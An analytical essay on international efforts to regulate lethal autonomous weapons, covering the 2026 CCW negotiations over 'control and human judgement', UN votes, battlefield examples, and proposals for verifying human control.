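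In June 2026 Trump ordered an update to the directive to reflect AI's growing capabilities, according to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In April the Pentagon had approved new targeting guidance without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the guidance says future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical decisions. This is compatible with the guidance, because the official was describing current practice. But if the Pentagon adopts such systems, its officials will decide what level of judgment is still "appropriate".

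The main weakness of leaving control to each state is that each can choose its own definition of an autonomous weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, warns that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Lundgren and Wood point out that in 2017 Britain defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction". No existing weapon came close to meeting that definition, so Britain could announce that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

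A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic raised the same problem inside the United States. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI was not reliable enough for them. AP reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use the technology in any way it considered lawful. Hegseth's position makes sense if the law is clear and the Pentagon applies it well. Amodei's objection concerned reliability, which a weapon review is supposed to check.

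### Does the danger lie in the weapon or its use?

At the March 2026 session in Geneva, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that many delegations thought this too weak. Pakistan argued that states should ask whether the safeguards can deal with new problems, not whether a phrase already appears in humanitarian law.

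The history of blinding lasers supports Pakistan's position, because it shows that existing law can cover a new weapon in principle and still leave each government to decide what the law requires. The law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether deliberate blinding counted. A 1988 US Army legal opinion concluded that it did not. The 1995 ban settled the question for its members, so they did not have to wait for an army to blind thousands of soldiers and a court to rule on it.

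Those who rely on existing law can reply that blinding is a harm, while autonomy is only a way of choosing targets. A laser designed to blind people does the same injury wherever a soldier fires it, but an autonomous weapon's effects depend much more on where and how an army uses it. A ban on using such weapons against people might lead a commander to shell a trench when a drone could have hit only the soldiers in it. This is a good argument against banning autonomous weapons altogether. It is much weaker against limiting their targets to objects that are military by nature, because that limit is itself a rule about use.

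The argument is weaker against a ban on small weapons that hunt people. Much of the danger is that these weapons may be cheap, numerous and easy to steal or copy, and a careful army's legal reviews cannot control what happens after someone else acquires them. The ICRC relies partly on this point. The point would be somewhat weaker if such weapons turned out to be hard to build without a large state's help, but drones made from commercial parts suggest otherwise.

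### A line without the major powers

The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement in November 2026, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other governments could write a treaty without them, as they did for mines. But South Korea argued in September that rules will be effective only if all the major military powers take part, and South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them to another forum.

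The mine ban shows that a treaty without the major powers can still reduce production and trade, and may even influence governments that refuse to join. It also shows that the members likely to leave first are those that feel threatened by a country outside the treaty. Finland and Poland left because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons would put members near Russia in the same position, and they might want to keep drones that can find soldiers without a radio link.

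Such a treaty might still keep these weapons away from police forces and out of civil wars, where the major powers' arsenals matter less. But it would be harder to enforce than the mine ban. Governments could stop much of the mine trade by closing arms factories' production lines, while a small workshop can buy a drone, add an explosive charge and copy the software that finds people.

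## Have states converged on human control? Talks, votes and battlefield practice

On Friday 4 September 2026, after three years of drafting, diplomats in Geneva adopted by consensus a report that calls for "control and human judgement" over lethal autonomous weapons. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Türkiye, but not Iran. The next day the Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The parties agreed on the wording, but it is less clear that they now expect the same conduct from one another, as a norm requires.

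### A change of word order

The December 2025 draft had called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". GGE on LAWS said states should ensure this by keeping the weapon under a responsible chain of command and limiting its targets, where and how long it operates, and how many attacks it makes. States should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure that someone can switch it off in time or that it disables itself.

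For the final session, the chairman, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, reversed the phrase to "control and human judgement". In the December version, "human" naturally applied to both nouns, but now it applies only to "judgement", so some of the control could come from software or regulations.

Israel's delegate said it wanted the change because the old phrase suggested continuous human control over a weapon while it operates, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Israel thought people could exercise their judgement earlier, when they design the weapon, plan the mission and launch it. The United States had made a related objection in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the US complaint that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term, that the law did not require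 it and that states interpreted such phrases differently.

Britain also supported the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only part of what keeps a weapon lawful. But Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human, and Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both words. Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the draft explained that people exercise the control. Bangladesh worried that people's role could become remote or procedural, since the draft let them exercise control "directly or indirectly".

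The two sides were closer than this quarrel suggests, since both accepted that human control need not mean a person firing the weapon. Singapore pointed out that an air-defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC wants much stricter rules than Singapore does, but it agreed that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, not necessarily to control the weapon directly. People can do much of that with limits they set before launch.

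They disagreed more seriously about whether the listed measures are compulsory. The ICRC told the meeting that armies need all of them for every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada said that the measures were not existing obligations, and that states should choose among them according to the circumstances rather than having to apply them all. Suppose a commander confines a drone to 5 square kilometres, but he cannot switch it off and it cannot disable itself. The ICRC would say that he lacks adequate control, while Canada might say that the small area is enough.

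### Which weapons the text covers

The December draft described a lethal autonomous weapon as a system that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". Because the final version defines these weapons by what they can do, a drone that can find and attack targets by itself would seem to count even when an operator is flying it by hand.

According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch also said in the last hours before adoption that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person gives it only a category of target, such as tanks, and it finds the tanks itself. This implies that a weapon does not count as autonomous if the people planning the attack have picked out a specific group of targets, such as one formation they have seen.

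If an officer sends drones against a column of 12 tanks on a particular road, the attack would therefore fall outside the definition, even if the drones select which tank each will hit. It would fall inside if he sent them to attack any tank in the valley. This is a sensible place to draw the line, because in the first case a person has looked at the specific targets. But the column may scatter and mix with other vehicles before the drones arrive, and nobody has said how much it can change before it is no longer the target the officer chose.

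### What the negotiators removed

The December draft included a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they could not use lawfully. In den Bosch deleted it on the Thursday of the final week. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia, which had wanted the text to deal with transfers, said the issue needed further work.

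The deleted paragraph would not have stopped much production, since few governments would admit to building a weapon they could not lawfully use. Its loss still matters because the text now has much the same gap as the Geneva Protocol, which did not cover stockpiles. The negotiators also dropped the wording that limited targets to those that are military by nature.

Austria, Türkiye and Russia read the result very differently. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that the text was well below its expectations. It complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript. It still wanted the text to become the basis for a treaty, and argued that more discussion without that aim would settle nothing.

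Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the text was a "technical reference". It said that "must" in the text only reflects duties a state already has, so the same sentence may require less of Türkiye than of a country that has joined more treaties. It added that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of control, according to a statement at the same preparatory meeting.

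Consensus was also easier because the text is not binding. Portugal's delegate said the group had more flexibility because it was not negotiating a treaty, and France made a similar point when it urged others to accept the draft. But a government that accepts a phrase because it creates no obligation may still refuse a binding commitment.

### Four votes in New York

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. These are the votes in favour in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament:

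| Year | In favour | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 164 | A report on the views of states |
| **2024** | 161 | Consultations in New York, open to all UN members |
| **2025** | 156 | Completion of the Geneva text, "with a view to future negotiation" |
| **2026** | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The 2025 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots (2025), and Anews reports that the ICRC cited the 2026 figure. Support has barely changed, but the request has become much more demanding. A government can ask for a report without expecting any limit on its own weapons, whereas a government that calls for negotiations at least accepts that a new instrument may be necessary.

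This is far more than the third of all states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expected a norm to spread quickly. But they also required support from the states without which the norm would be pointless. Russia voted against the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The United States voted for the first two and against the third.

The choice of forum matters because the Assembly decides by majority vote, while in Geneva a single state can block a decision. The Russian Foreign Ministry has called the CCW the only optimal platform and accused the sponsors of trying to start a parallel track in New York. It argues that the Geneva group includes all the key states working on the technology. This is a fair point, but Russia also wants to keep the veto it has in Geneva.

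### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

Support for a treaty also grew inside the CCW. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text. By August 2026 over 70 were, including 66 of the CCW's 128 parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Halfway through the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November, the campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The last increase may be smaller than it looks, because a state can favour a treaty in principle without being ready to negotiate on a particular draft.

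Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the CCW (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations. Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates instead told the group of experts to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, Los Angeles Times).

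The group is to develop an instrument on how existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The conference also failed to formally review the convention because of disputes over procedure. Delegates excluded campaigners and other observers from many of the discussions.

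Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", Yeni Şafak reports. Positions taken at the September session may explain the objection. Some governments had refused to accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, and Türkiye had ruled out a step towards a binding text. A mandate to negotiate would have implied that states had already decided to write new rules, and the United States and Russia wanted to keep that question open.

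The choice of verb may matter less than both sides think. In 2002 the CCW's members agreed to negotiate an instrument on unexploded munitions left behind after wars, and they adopted a binding protocol within a year. In 2007 they agreed to negotiate on cluster munitions, but those talks collapsed in 2011. A mandate to "elaborate" can also lead to a treaty, as it did after the General Assembly, on a Russian initiative, set up a committee in 2019 to draft a convention on cybercrime, which the Assembly adopted in 2024. But that mandate named a convention as the goal, and the one on autonomous weapons does not.

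Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both are right, but the decision in Geneva is weak evidence that states have converged. States that want a treaty and states that want to prevent one could both accept the mandate, because each side has until 2028 to secure the outcome it wants.

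### What armies are doing

Campaigners say drones have already attacked targets on their own in some conflicts, although armies have not widely deployed drones that do this. Such claims are hard to confirm, as Anews notes, because public information often doesn't show what the human operator did. Many reports also don't distinguish between uses of AI that leave very different decisions to people.

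| What the system does | Example | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggests targets** | Israel's Lavender software in Gaza | Whether to approve each target |
| **Steers a drone during the last part of its flight** | Many attack drones in Ukraine | Which object to hit |
| **Searches an area and chooses a target** | Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's V2U, according to claims by a manufacturer and by Ukrainian intelligence | Where and when to launch, and what kind of target to look for |

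The best-documented use in Ukraine is steering drones near the end of their flight. An operator watching through the drone's camera marks a vehicle, and software keeps the drone on course if jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CSIS, wrote that this kind of guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Armies have a strong reason to want it, since at the lower rates they need five to ten drones for each hit.

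A person still chooses the target. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone that loses contact 1 kilometre from a truck needs 36 seconds to reach it. A civilian could climb into the truck in that time and the operator could not stop the drone, but a gunner cannot call back an artillery shell either. The drone would fall outside the Geneva definition because a person selected the truck.

Evidence for weapons that select their own targets is much weaker. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told *New Scientist* that its Scout drone had carried out some attacks without human oversight. Ukraine's military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select its own targets. Saker had a commercial interest in its claim, and Ukraine had reason to make Russia look reckless. Neither claim established how often drones selected their own targets.

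A report that a weapon can attack on its own is easily taken as a report that it has killed someone, as happened with drones used in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating soldiers there, and that the weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator. News reports described this as perhaps the first killing by an autonomous weapon. But the panel had not shown that a drone chose a target by itself or that one of these drones killed anyone, and the manufacturer said an operator had to approve each attack.

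Lavender raises the opposite problem. In 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that the software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to check that the target was a man. The sources also said the army knew the software was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied using software to identify militants and described the system as a database analysts used to cross-check information.

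At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. If the error rate was right, about 3,700 of the names were wrong, and a reviewer who checked only each target's sex would have missed nearly all of them. Yet Lavender is outside the Geneva definition because a person approves each target and other people carry out the strike. If the magazine's account is accurate, these officers had less real control than a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against radars in an empty desert.

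### Does routine use set the real norm?

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018), the political scientists Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue that scholars overlook how armed forces create standards of appropriate conduct when they design, test and use weapons, often before diplomats have discussed them. Engineers give the machine one more task because it works faster, officers get used to it, and the remaining human role comes to seem normal without anyone having to argue in public that less control is acceptable.

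Bode tested part of this argument with Tom Watts in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems. Over several decades, armies had automated more of the tracking and attacking of incoming aircraft and missiles. Operators became supervisors with only seconds to judge whether a complex system was right, and often too little information to question it. Bode and Watts concluded that the use of these systems had quietly set a low standard for human control, while governments in Geneva spoke as though it was still undecided.

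This explains well why Singapore could use air defence to argue against requiring control throughout a weapon's operation. Air defence was already an established practice, and that had become a reason to draft the rule around it. If armies spend the next two years buying drones that search for trucks, their delegates may make the same argument for those drones in 2028.

But common practice does not always become a norm. Soldiers loot in many wars, and this has not made looting acceptable. Governments have also treated air defence as a special case, because the targets are mostly missiles and the alternative may be losing a ship. The Pentagon's exemption for such systems does not cover weapons that target people. Bode and Huelss would be right about weapons that target soldiers only if armies started defending the practice as normal, and so far armies mostly insist that a person made the decision.

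The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much that insistence can leave unsettled. When Anthropic refused to give way on fully autonomous weapons in February 2026, Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, which Anthropic challenged in court. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said shared its principle of human responsibility for the use of force.

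OpenAI's published contract language bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. But the Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate" human judgment rather than control, so the clause may rule out very little. As Bode and Huelss would expect, the government punished one supplier for asking for a fixed limit and accepted another that let the limit follow the Pentagon's own policy.

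### What the public will accept

The December draft repeated an old principle of humanitarian law that protects people under "the dictates of public conscience" where no treaty applies. Campaigners use this principle to argue that public opposition to autonomous weapons has legal weight. In an Ipsos poll conducted in 28 countries for the Stop Killer Robots campaign in late 2020, 61 per cent of respondents opposed the use of these weapons and 21 per cent supported it. Two-thirds of the opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill.

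That opposition depends on how the question is framed. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz gave Americans different reasons for developing or using the weapons. Respondents were much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops, and more willing to develop them when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. The surveys on nuclear weapons found a similar pattern. Ukrainians already face both conditions, so a poll taken in peacetime may not predict what people will tolerate in war.

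### A first step or a disagreement in disguise?

Optimists can read the September text as a first focal point. Schelling found that a one-sided proposal could guide people's choices if it was the only proposal, and every future negotiator will start from this text. The text also ruled out some positions. After years of objecting to "human control", the United States accepted a report with "control" in it, and campaigners accepted that people may exercise control in advance. The members now have a common description of the weapons, which they had lacked for a decade.

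The less hopeful reading is that governments can agree on the words and still keep opposite expectations. Schelling's players had to choose the same letter, which needs no interpretation. Austria and Türkiye chose the same phrase, but Austria thinks it should become a treaty and Türkiye thinks it changes nothing. Present evidence favors this reading. States agree about easy cases, such as a weapon that nobody can limit at all, but not about the cheap drones with a search mode that their armies are most likely to buy.

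Their conduct before 2028 could change that judgement. The first sign of real convergence would be in military manuals. The phrase "control and human judgement" would have begun to acquire a shared meaning if the United States, Israel, Türkiye and Russia each told their officers to set a maximum area and time for every search, and the figures were similar for similar weapons. Manuals that only repeated the phrase and left the rest to commanders would not show convergence.

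Purchases would be more convincing evidence than manuals, because they cost money. An army that paid extra for drones that shut down at the edge of a set area, or turned down a longer search because its officers could not foresee the targets, would be giving something up to follow the rule. The group drafting the text could make the list of measures compulsory or, as Canada prefers, let states choose from it. Major powers that accepted a compulsory list, even in a text that was not legally binding, would have moved further than they did in September.

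The hardest test of the norm would come after a mistake. Suppose a drone searching for military trucks kills the passengers of a bus. A government that had accepted the norm would probably investigate, explain who had set the drone's limits and tighten them, or at least deny that the drone had selected the target itself. Even a false denial would show that the government expected condemnation, as Iraq's denials that it had used gas did in the 1980s. If the government instead admitted that the drone had selected the bus, called this ordinary practice and heard few complaints from other governments, Bode and Huelss would be right about where the norm had settled.

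## Could anyone check that a human was in control?

If a drone killed the passengers of a bus and the drone's owner insisted that an operator had chosen the target, other governments would struggle to prove otherwise. The same aircraft can attack under remote control or under the control of its own computer, and the explosion looks the same from the ground either way. The physicist Jürgen Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the only difference may be in the software.

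An operator's decision to attack gives off nothing that an inspector could detect, whereas other arms limits cover things that can be measured. Even a nuclear explosion in a tunnel shakes the ground a little, and inspectors can test soil for traces of a nerve agent. The 1987 missile treaty raised a problem similar to the one with drones, because the banned SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off.

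### Before the weapon reaches the battlefield

A government could start by showing others its legal review of a weapon. A full review would explain what the sensors respond to and when they fail, which could help an enemy, so most states would share only a summary. The summary would prove only that lawyers had looked at some version of the weapon. But *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that AI may behave differently when it meets new inputs and may perform worse after deployment. Lundgren and Wood think a weapon that kept learning in the field almost certainly couldn't go through the testing armies need to do before using it.

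A ban on all armed drones would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays or attachment points under the wings. Altmann would prefer this but thinks it is too late, since about 40 countries have armed drones and will not give them up soon. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, suggest a narrower ban on all armed small drones, whatever their software. A state would have to reveal little more than its drones' size and payload. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile, whether or not a particular missile carried a nuclear warhead. But since 2022, small drones have become one of the main weapons on both sides in Ukraine, and few armies would now accept such a ban.

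Inspectors could also ask to read the software. Armies would probably refuse, because the code might expose weaknesses. Even if they agreed, they could install a different version once the inspectors had left. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, consider building the permitted behaviour into chips that nobody can rewrite, or fitting devices that alert inspectors to any change. They warn that an innocent update on the eve of a war could then look like preparation to cheat.

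Training is easier to watch. Under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military openness in Europe, governments have invited one another's officers to observe large exercises, and Altmann wants similar visits for drone exercises. Observers could count operators as well as aircraft. If three operators launch 60 drones that hit 60 separate targets within a minute, nobody is choosing each target during the attack. The host would reveal some of its tactics, but rival governments have accepted that before. However, an observed exercise might not show how the army behaves when no one is watching.

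Outsiders would learn more from watching a weapons test, including how often the weapon fails, so a rival is much less likely to invite them. Even if invited, they would see only one version of the software on one test range. Stop Killer Robots has also urged caution about tests that rely on "realistic simulations".

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that routine inspections and national intelligence would together deter serious cheating, since a programme large enough to threaten other states would be large enough to notice. This is persuasive for big, expensive weapons, but less so for software that a workshop can load onto a cheap drone and test at the front.

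### Sealing the record of an attack

Since nobody can prove in advance that a drone will not attack by itself, Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed checking afterwards that a person had ordered each attack. Their treaty would ban autonomous attacks, except by some supervised systems that defend people against incoming missiles and shells. For remotely operated weapons, the checks would work like this:

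1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The drone separately records when it fired.
2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the record.
3. A "glass box", so called because its design is public, stores the hash and the time. The station also sends its hash to a box on the drone, which shows that the two were in contact.
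4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the inspectors ask for the record of a particular attack and compute its hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack.

An enemy who stole the hashes would learn nothing from them. According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), the physicist Richard Garwin suggested a similar use of cryptography in 1990, for declaring where NATO and Soviet forces were in Europe.

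Inspectors could choose attacks at random and ask for their records. Suppose an army makes 10,000 drone attacks in a year, and 100 of them had no operator. A sample of 100 records would have about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of those attacks, and a sample of 300 about a 95 per cent chance. Inspectors could also ask about attacks that looked suspicious, such as a swarm that split into more groups than any plausible number of operators could steer.

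The calculation assumes that every attack is in the register. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the record was complete or truthful when the army made it. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove which person gave a command. Drones that explode on impact would have to send their data to the station first, but armies want autonomy largely because jamming cuts that link. Altmann says the rules for such drones, and possible ways of cheating, need more research.

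He also thinks the extra cost would be negligible, since armies already record their remote attacks, but that leaves out the political risk of sharing the recordings. Footage of a strike that killed civilians could become evidence of a war crime, so a government might refuse to hand it over even if an operator had been in control throughout. But a government that had obeyed the rule could use its records to clear itself of a false accusation. Rivals might accept the scheme for that reason, at least in peacetime.

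The Geneva talks have moved away from what such records would require. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) criticises negotiators for deleting wording that weapons' effects should be "traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. Most governments now want to allow some autonomous weapons within limits, and the ICRC (2026) warns that their users will probably not know who or what the weapons will strike. There would then be no operator's choice of target to record. A sealed file could instead contain the limits the commander set before launch, although Gubrud and Altmann did not design their scheme for that.

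### What investigators can learn afterwards

Wreckage can show what a drone was able to do. Ukraine's claims about Russia's V2U, for example, drew on parts from captured drones, including a small commercial computer suited to running AI. But a drone that can choose its own target may still have been under an operator's control when it crashed.

Even when the attacker is known, it is hard to establish what people did, because missile fragments can show who made the missile but not whether an officer checked the target. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 170 people, most of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) blames out-of-date information in Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting platform, citing an investigation by Military Times. But the Arms Control Association's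 *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* says it is unclear whether AI played a part.

Soldiers and analysts can sometimes fill that gap. The claim that an Israeli officer spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target came from a source who spoke to journalists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and interviews can test whether people are following loosely defined commitments, whereas technical methods can often check only narrow claims. "Meaningful human control" is loosely defined, so whistleblowers and interviews could help check it. But a government at war is unlikely to let its enemy interview its drone crews, and whistleblowing is much riskier in a dictatorship than in a democracy.

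### Why checks on large AI systems don't carry over

Researchers have worked out more detailed checks for the largest AI systems. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure a data centre's power use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds usage logs from cloud companies and audits of major data centres.

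These methods depend on the size of the project. Baker and colleagues consider projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, which need buildings and a great deal of electricity. A drone can recognise a truck with one small computer. Lamberth and Scharre explain that running a trained model takes much less computing than training it, and that models spread easily once they are public. Chip controls might slow the development of the most advanced military AI, but they wouldn't reveal whether a particular drone had an operator. Of the methods that Baker and colleagues describe, only intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowing also apply to small weapons.

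### Which limits could be a number?

No instrument can measure human control as a whole, but some parts of it are easier to check. How long a weapon may search is the simplest part to write as a number. States set a time limit in 1907, when they required drifting mines to become harmless within an hour. An engineer can examine a captured drone and estimate how long it can fly. If its battery lasts 25 minutes, it cannot search for ten hours, whatever its software. But a drone that can fly for ten hours may have been limited to a 20-minute search, and outsiders would need its owner's records to confirm that.

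Physical limits help much less with area. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone with 20 minutes of battery could reach anywhere within 33 kilometres, a circle of about 3,500 square kilometres, so a limit of 5 square kilometres would exist only in its software. But the location of a strike is often public. If commanders had to record the permitted area in a sealed file before launch, inspectors could later check whether the strike fell inside that area. A numerical threshold for area is therefore possible, but only with such records.

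Outsiders can count attacks more easily. A drone that explodes on its target can attack only once, and inspectors can count how many bombs a larger drone carries. A cap of one attack per weapon would be easy to check, but it would barely restrain an army that launched 500 single-use drones. A cap on the number of attacks that follow from one human decision would restrain that army more, but outsiders can't see where one decision ends and the next begins, so they would again need records.

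A ban on autonomous weapons that target people is one of the clearest limits anyone has proposed, but it is also one of the hardest to prove that a state has broken. The type of target is a category, so a numerical threshold would not make the ban easier to check. Observers can see what a weapon hit, but not what its software was set to target. If a drone kills a soldier on foot, the software may have been set to target people, it may have mistaken him for a vehicle, or an operator may have chosen him lawfully.

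### Minutes for each target

A minimum time for human review would also be easy to write down, and the war in Iran gives an idea of how fast officers may have to work. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before they had it. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The table shows how much review time each target would get if 20 officers, or only two, shared the work; both staffing numbers are invented.

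| | 1,000 targets a day | 500 a day | 300 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 officers** | 29 minutes each | 58 minutes each | 96 minutes each |
| **2 officers** | 3 minutes each | 6 minutes each | 10 minutes each |

If 20 officers spent all 24 hours of a day on 1,000 targets, they would have 28,800 minutes between them, or about 29 minutes per target. If each worked a single eight-hour shift instead, the time would fall to under ten minutes per target with 20 officers and under one minute with two.

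Outsiders can estimate how many targets an army strikes, but they rarely know how many people reviewed them or when. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says that American forces began with a long-standing target list, so officers may have studied many of the targets well before the war. That makes a short review on the day of a strike less alarming. But if out-of-date information caused the strike on the school in Minab, a one-minute look at a recent photograph might have prevented it, while a careful review from before the building became a school would not have.

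An average also doesn't show how officers divide their time. Twenty officers could spend five minutes on each of 900 radars and runways and still have about four hours for each of the other 100 targets. That would probably be better than spending 29 minutes on every target. And an officer who trusts the software too much can spend half an hour just reading the software's reasons for its recommendation.

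A minimum review time of a few minutes could still rule out reviews too short for anybody to think, though meeting it would prove little. Armies could learn more by mixing wrong targets into an exercise and counting how many the reviewers reject. They might well do this in private, but few would want an enemy to see a poor score.

### Can a limit last if nobody can check it?

Altmann argues that a rule without verification encourages even honest states to cheat, because each fears that a rival has secretly kept the weapon. GIGA, a German research institute, also calls for both treaty obligations and verification.

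The best reply is in Gubrud and Altmann's own 2013 paper, which lists bans that states regularly respect although the treaties contain no means of checking compliance, such as those on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect. Wan and colleagues looked at 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. They also found that states made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Governments that insist on inspectors may therefore have to wait a long time for a rule. But the number of treaties without oversight does not show how many of them worked.

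The bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers are also poor comparisons. They have no inspectors, but states can still detect many breaches because the evidence is in the victim's body. A surgeon, for example, can recognise the damage from an expanding bullet. The ban on biological weapons is a closer comparison to autonomous weapons, and the Soviet Union broke it for two decades.

Rivalry makes the problem worse. Lamberth and Scharre cite political scientist James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same, and that "unilateral restraint is rare". Without a way to check, even a false suspicion that one side had broken the rules could lead the other to break them.

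Those who trust humanitarian law can point out that many armies employ lawyers to advise commanders on expected harm to civilians, even though outsiders can't see what a commander expected. Armies also have their own reasons to control a weapon that might attack their own trucks. A rule without inspections would probably restrain armies that already want to keep control, but it would do much less to restrain a rival that expected to win by giving up control.

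Part of the disagreement is historical, and researchers could make progress on it with the treaties that Wan and colleagues collected. For each agreement without oversight, researchers could record whether a breach would leave visible evidence and whether armies wanted the weapon. If these agreements often lasted even when armies wanted the weapon and breaches were hard to see, Altmann's fear would look exaggerated.

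Governments could test the technical part in an exercise, much as Britain and Norway once practised verifying the dismantling of a mock nuclear warhead. Several states, ideally including one that opposes a treaty, could stage 200 mock attacks with identical drones. Operators would choose the targets in half of the attacks and software would choose them in the rest, sometimes outside the commander's limits. One group of inspectors would have only witness accounts and what the drones left behind, while another would also have sealed records. A separate team would try to learn the army's tactics from everything the inspectors received. *Navigating International Humanitarian Law in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (Puscas, 2026) introduces a collection of realistic scenarios, published by UNIDIR in July 2026, that the organisers could use.

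If inspectors with the records judged attacks little better than chance, the case for verification would be much weaker. If they judged most attacks correctly and the other team learned almost nothing about tactics, opponents could no longer reject a treaty by claiming that checking is impossible. Neither result would show whether a government that was losing a war would hand over its records.
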